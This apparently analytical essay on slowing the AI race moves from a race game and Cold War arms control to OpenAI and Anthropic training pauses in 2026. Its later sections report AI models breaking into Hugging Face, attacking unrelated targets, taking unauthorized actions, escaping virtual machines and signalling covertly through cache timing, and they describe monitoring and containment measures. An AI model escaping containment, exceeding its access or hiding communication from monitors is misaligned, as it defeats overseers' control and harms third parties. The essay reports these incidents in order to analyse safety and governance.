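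Players who chose Unsafe in the first round had 34 percent higher odds of choosing it later. After accounting for the rival's moves and the state of the race, the figure falls to 24 percent and is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. The link might reflect early momentum, in which the first moves set the course of the whole race, or it might reflect some players' general preference for Unsafe. The experiment can't separate these explanations because players chose their own opening moves.

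A simple model that accompanies the experiment shows how momentum could arise. Some of its players copy their rival's previous move. If two copiers open with the same move, whether Safe or Unsafe, they repeat it in every later round. But this lock-in follows from the assumption that they copy without exception. The real players were much less predictable, and they chose Safe in about 42 percent of decisions after the first round.

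### From players to companies

*Humans Are More Diverse*, the follow-up study in which language models play the same game, says the game is useful because researchers can change one thing at a time and see how choices respond. The game doesn't fully model a real AI company. The study also gives a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for companies. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and their choices sometimes changed when the researchers presented the same game differently.

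The experiment suggests that people in a race may react more to each other than to the size of the risk. If strangers playing for a few pounds do this, it is reasonable to look for the same tendency among executives who watch each other's product launches every week. But the experiment gives no basis for estimating how strong the tendency would be in companies, because players had at most two minutes per move and no way to make a promise, while companies decide over years, through boards, investors and staff, and can talk to their rivals.

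The game also leaves out some of what makes a late-stage AI race dangerous. A setback in the game hurts only the winner, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt everyone. Progress doesn't speed up, so the game can't show whether cooperation becomes harder as AI improves. Players can go back to Safe in any round, but they can't agree to end the race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown, to test whether players can break out of a cycle of Unsafe moves before it reinforces itself.

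## The nuclear arms race as a race that slowed late

The nuclear arms race shows that rivals can slow a dangerous race decades after missing the first chance to stop it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons, and some of the people involved thought there would be no second chance. By 1986 the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads. But from 1972 they also agreed on limits, and they later dismantled most of their weapons.

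### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed giving up this monopoly in stages. A UN authority would control the raw materials and run every nuclear activity with a military use, because the committee thought inspecting national programs wouldn't be enough. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States in the negotiations, and Baruch made the plan harsher, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

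Baruch presented his version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June, in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under it, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators.

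Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. American policymakers thought they needed the bomb because their postwar army was too small to defend Europe. The Soviet government feared that inspections would show an attacker where its nuclear facilities were, and it expected the United States to dominate any UN agency. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the Americans could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

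In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either.

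"Now, if ever, is the time to act," Baruch told the commission, because he expected building a bomb to get faster. In 1946 another country might have needed several years. Once the knowledge had spread and many countries had nuclear plants, a government that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Some people used similar reasoning to argue for war. According to someone who heard him speak, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, because afterwards it would be too late. Believing that time is running out can therefore be dangerous in itself. Others saw no hurry. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

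The chance to create a central atomic authority did not last. A 2026 essay, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, argues that the Soviet test effectively ended it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker than such an authority would have been. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the two governments could have agreed even in 1946. They call the failure "overdetermined" and think that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength, might have prevented it. If they are right, there was no realistic chance to miss, and we can learn little from the episode about what happens when people miss one. The arms race still shows that rivals can agree on limits long after a race has begun.

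### The limits that came later

The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, and the total kept growing until 1986. Four agreements limited parts of these arsenals.

| Agreement | What it limited | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | US about 1,700, USSR about 2,350 | Frozen at about those levels |
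| Intermediate-range treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US 846, USSR 1,846 | None by mid-1991 |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range warheads | More than 10,000 each in 1990 | Fewer than 6,000 each in 2001 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads | US 1,800, Russia 1,537 in 2011 | US 1,350, Russia 1,444 in 2018 |

The two START treaties used different counting rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

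The 1972 freeze came 26 years after Baruch's speech and did fairly little. It covered launchers but not warheads, and both countries put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads kept rising for another 14 years. Also in 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of the 1946 failure, warned in its foreword that the future of the world might well depend on the next round of talks. Those talks produced a treaty that the United States never ratified, but the large cuts followed anyway.

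The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed, according to expert estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Their combined total has fallen by about seven-eighths since 1986. Treaties account for only part of the fall, because both governments also retired thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty after the Cold War.

### Why limits became possible

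Countries seldom agree to limit weapons, even though limits save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the risks of inspection. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A country could remove this fear by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who can prove compliance may also discover targets and weaknesses. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to show compliance without leaving the inspected country too vulnerable.

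In their model, one country might arm in secret while the other watches. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the deal can deter cheating when

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the rival detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is what the two countries save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, *G* is what the cheater gains from the new weapon compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If *p* is 0.1, the rival needs a 22 percent chance of detecting the effort each period. If *p* is 0.2, it needs about 63 percent, so weapons that a country can build quickly require much better monitoring.

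The second condition is that the inspecting country does not learn so much that it would rather attack or outbuild its rival than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions.

The limits the superpowers agreed on depended partly on what they could verify. A proposed freeze failed in 1964 because checking it would have required inspectors on each other's territory. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarines, so the negotiators limited those but not the missiles themselves. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because their mobile launchers could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The final treaty allowed intrusive but limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could tell a banned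 missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's technical details.

The arms race also made limits easier to check. Baruch wanted to abolish the bomb, and in a world without bombs a single hidden one would matter a great deal. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance of power less. By 1972 each superpower had thousands of warheads and could retaliate after a first strike, so a few hidden missiles would have made little difference. The buildup that made this kind of agreement easier also exposed both countries to decades of nuclear danger.

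Stable deterrence only partly explains why the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that they also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which both feared could lead to war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought an advantage over the Soviet Union, as well as disarmament and stability, in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

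Cost and leadership mattered too, especially in the 1980s. Late in that decade, outside scholars estimated that the Soviet military was consuming 15 to 17 percent of national output. Mikhail Gorbachev's government reconsidered the old Soviet objection to inspections. At a meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff warned that inspectors would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military more than they would endanger the country. A different leader might well have kept refusing inspections.

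### Where arms control failed

A list of treaties gives too hopeful a picture of arms control. Coe and Vaynman also study the interwar period and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Together with the Cold War, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and most of that spending took place without agreed limits.

Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not aircraft, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Intrusive inspections might have solved this problem, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain opposed them, partly because inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material were.

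Even a country that has stopped a weapons program may be unable to prove it without taking risks it finds unacceptable. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

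### How the limits ended

Restraint isn't locked in either. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

New START broke down more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, which refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller.

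On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) also reports that negotiators wanted new talks to start quickly, and *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Their agreement is a statement of intent and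 doesn't limit any weapons.

The two countries are free to race again now that the treaty has ended, but replacing the dismantled warheads to return to 1986 levels would take years. Developers could reverse an AI pause much faster, because they would still have their chips and trained models.

### How far the analogy carries

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the arms limits of the 1970s as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake. The limits do show that this is possible, which refutes the claim that great powers never slow a race once it is under way. But one race between one pair of rivals gives little idea of how likely such cooperation is.

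The nuclear arms race is also one that people survived, which Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, credits partly to "a good deal of luck". If the chance of nuclear war was 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one between the first Soviet test in 1949 and the treaty of 1987 was only 46 percent. But the chance of avoiding one over any 18 months was 97 percent, so the rivals could usually fail at one negotiation and try again. The comparable figure for the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff was only 25 percent. In a takeoff that short, the eight years between the failed freeze of 1964 and the successful one of 1972 would be far too long.

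The two races also differ in what they produce. A warhead can sit in a silo for decades and causes a disaster only if someone launches it or there is an accident. A misaligned superintelligence might act on its own as soon as it exists, and by then it would be too late for a treaty.

Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference, which undermines the most encouraging part of the nuclear precedent. Extra warheads add little once a country can reliably retaliate, but the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau. If it has none, a small secret advance will matter at least as much late in the race as it does early on. They also note that everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the risk of AI accidents is more theoretical. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about each other than the Soviet Union and the United States did in 1946, and their interests are less opposed.

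A large data center resembles a battleship to inspectors because it is hard to hide and slow to build. Software is more like interwar aircraft production, since the same code may have civilian and military uses, and software is much easier to copy and conceal than a data center. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that governments should find it easier to agree on limits for chips and data centers than for algorithms. Commercial ownership might help, because inspections reveal fewer military secrets at civilian sites. That advantage would shrink if governments moved military work into the same buildings.

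Speed alone doesn't rule out a deal in their model. If inspections were perfect and revealed nothing else of military value, two countries could reach a deal even on a weapon that a cheater could build quickly and its rival could answer only slowly. The rival would know about the breach at once, so it would be no worse off than without a deal. Real inspectors take time to find a breach, and Gan's model of a pause shows that by then it may be too late for a country to respond. A deal in a fast AI race therefore needs better inspections than the nuclear treaties had, and there is less time to develop them.

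## The company slowdowns of 2026 and the state of safety work

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers of 2026, slowed parts of their work within weeks of their first serious accidents, without a treaty or a law. Most of these slowdowns lasted only a few weeks. The superpowers, by comparison, took 26 years to get from the Baruch Plan to their first limit on missiles.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
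|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | September 20 to October 1 |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

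### A request for brakes

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Later that month, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

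The statement did not yet call for a slowdown, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and its supporters disagreed about whether there should be one. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. OpenAI endorsed the statement, but said in a reply quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

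In a comment under the statement, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training.

### The summer pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes several pauses of different lengths. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs tested how the models behaved.

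The company also slowed down because it concluded on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, not only before release. The company therefore paused in August partly to follow a rule it had written 16 months earlier.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments and extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

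OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company would act alone in the meantime, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. He also said that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

Around the end of August, Anthropic also disclosed a pause. One of its models had taken unauthorized actions during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built an automatic monitor. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed closed until someone could review them by hand.

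In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step. He wanted all the leading companies to slow down predictably and in a way outsiders could verify, instead of each deciding for itself when to stop.

### From an essay to a second accident

In early September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Soon afterwards, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

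Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had sacrificed individual members for the group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

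Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

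Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. However, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk endorsed no specific policy and that neither he nor Altman accepted the whole plan.

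On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got onto the internet through a faulty setting, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports. It then reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, restarted on October 1.

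The summer's repairs had not been enough. OpenAI had left some connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set its own AI agents to attack the system, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. Some agents escaped from their virtual machines, and others found a way to signal to each other by changing the contents of a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load.

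OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of web pages, without live internet access. Adler had doubted that this would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone, since its researchers might have to move into the data centers, but the stored copy makes that largely unnecessary. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced the change, so neither company acted alone for long.

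OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the safety measures the company had added by mid-November. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI had also started writing safety cases and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt.

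The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a legal version of the 14-day rule. Every leading company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives several reasons to be unimpressed by Anthropic's slowdown. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of October 26, where it listed the delay among the risks to investors. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out on September 22, while OpenAI's training was paused, and two more on November 9.

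The criticism about verification is fair, though a company would run a serious legal risk if it described an invented delay in a stock market filing. Outsiders have a harder time judging why a company stops. When OpenAI paused in August, some observers asked whether companies might use safety to explain away a training run that was going badly. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a company in that position may have several reasons to postpone a large training run.

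### Two to three days

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 percent of the delay.

The estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. The simulated company postpones one pretraining run until January. Meanwhile, its staff can keep looking for better algorithms with the models they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. Lifland gives the median of a wide range of results and thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

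The 14-day rule has a larger effect because the wait recurs. Each new model has to wait before it can help with the next, and by the time nearly all white-collar work is automated, the waits add up to more than one full period. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for this longer wait assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

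In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" compared with the gaps between competitors. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right only if they are measuring different things. A new model may well reach customers six weeks late, and Anthropic could lose sales to a rival in the meantime. But if Anthropic's research reaches the dangerous level only three days late, its sacrifice would be mostly commercial, because it would have given up only about three days of its lead in the race that matters most for safety.

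Anthropic's case for the delay depends on more than its length. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers build their systems, and isn't a fixed probability like the roll of a die. Six weeks of security work could therefore be valuable even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, provided the work is finished before the model exists. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar point about the August pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), where she says that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period.

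He also expects other companies to copy good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Events that autumn offer some support for his view. Within days, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and the two companies restricted internet access within weeks of each other. But both had suffered similar accidents, so OpenAI might have cut off the internet anyway. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that neither company has given its evaluators everything that "employee-like access" suggests, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. thezvi also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top,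 and so encourages others to join both races.

The deepest disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks companies can make the risk very small with the right choices, and he rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate something like Plan A. Six weeks is very little on either view, about a ninth of the shortest period that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk.

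### Why the pauses stay short

Competition has shaped the companies' safety rules as well as their schedules. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before its summer accidents, Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause. Firstpost quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Months later Kaplan signed the July statement, and Anthropic slowed down twice without waiting for its competitors. The written rules may therefore understate what a company will do after a scare, but they also leave it free to do less.

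Competition law makes a joint pause difficult. Amodei conceded in September that some useful kinds of coordination are legally risky without government support. A week later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives companies a reason to slow down separately, although in Gan's model a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would.

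Investors have been less of an obstacle than one might expect. OpenAI paused in August just as shareholders were complaining that its revenue had grown by only 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. Anthropic had warned in its filing that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors, yet its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. Some of that rise came from index funds, which had to buy the stock because it was joining major indexes that day, but investors did not punish the company. They may approve of caution or have concluded that a six-week delay would do Anthropic almost no harm.

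Neither the United States nor China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, has agreed to slow down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two countries took steps that month towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them handle an accident but wouldn't limit what either side builds.

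On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, in The Next Web, reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

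### Capability doubles while safety evidence lags

METR measures AI progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, 2026, METR found that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

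At that rate, time horizons grow by about 9 percent in 14 days, 30 percent in six weeks and a factor of ten in a year. So even a company that stopped all its progress for six weeks would put off less than half a doubling, and Anthropic's delay doesn't stop all its progress.

Researchers from METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, a week-long pause prevents about twice as much new capability as it would have a year earlier, but without a pause, people have about half as long to study each new level of capability before the next one arrives.

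Safety work has not obviously kept up. METR's October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gave METR's best guess that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

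If safety measures count as mature only when the evidence would convince competent outsiders, Anthropic's were not mature in October. The finding is also worrying because METR attributes the low risk to the model's limited capabilities. That argument becomes less convincing with every doubling, and only better safeguards or better evidence of alignment could replace it.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could let researchers read a model's aims directly and depend less on its behavior in tests. On December 3, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team was moving away from seeking a complete explanation of neural networks, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic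 already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

If METR's trend held, the time horizon would double five times in eighteen months, from 27 hours to more than 860, or about five months of full-time work. The trend could break, but the tools the team is planning would have to work on models far more capable than today's.

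OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from its own accidents. Because it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, it depends heavily on containment and monitoring, and it tests both with its strongest models. This is progress since July, when it monitored only some of its training. But the attacks by OpenAI's own agents show how many holes a careful company can leave after two months of repairs.

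Immature evidence also complicates pacing. Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but expects constant disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing risk is so poor. His group prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Regulators could enforce a cap without deciding whether a particular model is safe, though they would still have to check what the computers were doing.

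### Exits from the race, or stops along the way

On a hopeful reading, the slowdowns show that companies can still leave a race, and will sometimes slow down alone, even when AI does a growing share of the research. Two leading companies stopped valuable work without waiting for a binding agreement. Investors accepted the slowdowns, and rivals copied some of the precautions. The reasons for stopping also improved, since OpenAI acted after accidents but Anthropic postponed its next model without an accident prompting it.

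On a more pessimistic reading, the companies were still racing during these slowdowns. OpenAI needed secure training environments to continue training, so it would have had to repair them even if it cared only about winning. Research continued during Anthropic's delay, and both companies kept releasing models. In the six-state model, a pause like this adds a path that leaves the race and returns directly to it, and no number of such paths would make the safe outcome reachable. The outcome depends on whether a pause can last until the safety work is done.

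The record so far fits the pessimistic reading better, mainly because the pauses slowed progress so little. But the hopeful reading could still be right even if the first pauses are short, because companies that have practiced stopping, built monitors and let evaluators in might find a longer pause easier to arrange.

If Anthropic starts pretraining in January 2027 as scheduled, outsiders will learn little unless the company publishes the standard it had to meet and its evaluators confirm that it did. If it extends the delay because the safety work isn't finished, that would support the hopeful reading, especially if a rival has just released a stronger model.

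METR's measurements could be more informative than any announcement. If companies really slow their research, time horizons should take longer to double, and METR should find that Anthropic's internal progress has stopped accelerating. If time horizons still double every three or four months after several more pauses, the race has continued through them. A longer doubling time alone wouldn't prove restraint, because shortages of chips or ideas could have the same effect. To tell the difference, evaluators inside the companies would have to check how much computing power goes into making models more capable.

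OpenAI and Google could adopt Anthropic's 14-day rule or use those two weeks to gain ground. If they gain ground and Anthropic then shortens its waiting period or widens the exemption for safety research, competition will have undone the rule without anyone formally withdrawing it. The strongest evidence of an exit would be a leading company staying paused under a standard it announced in advance while a rival overtakes it.
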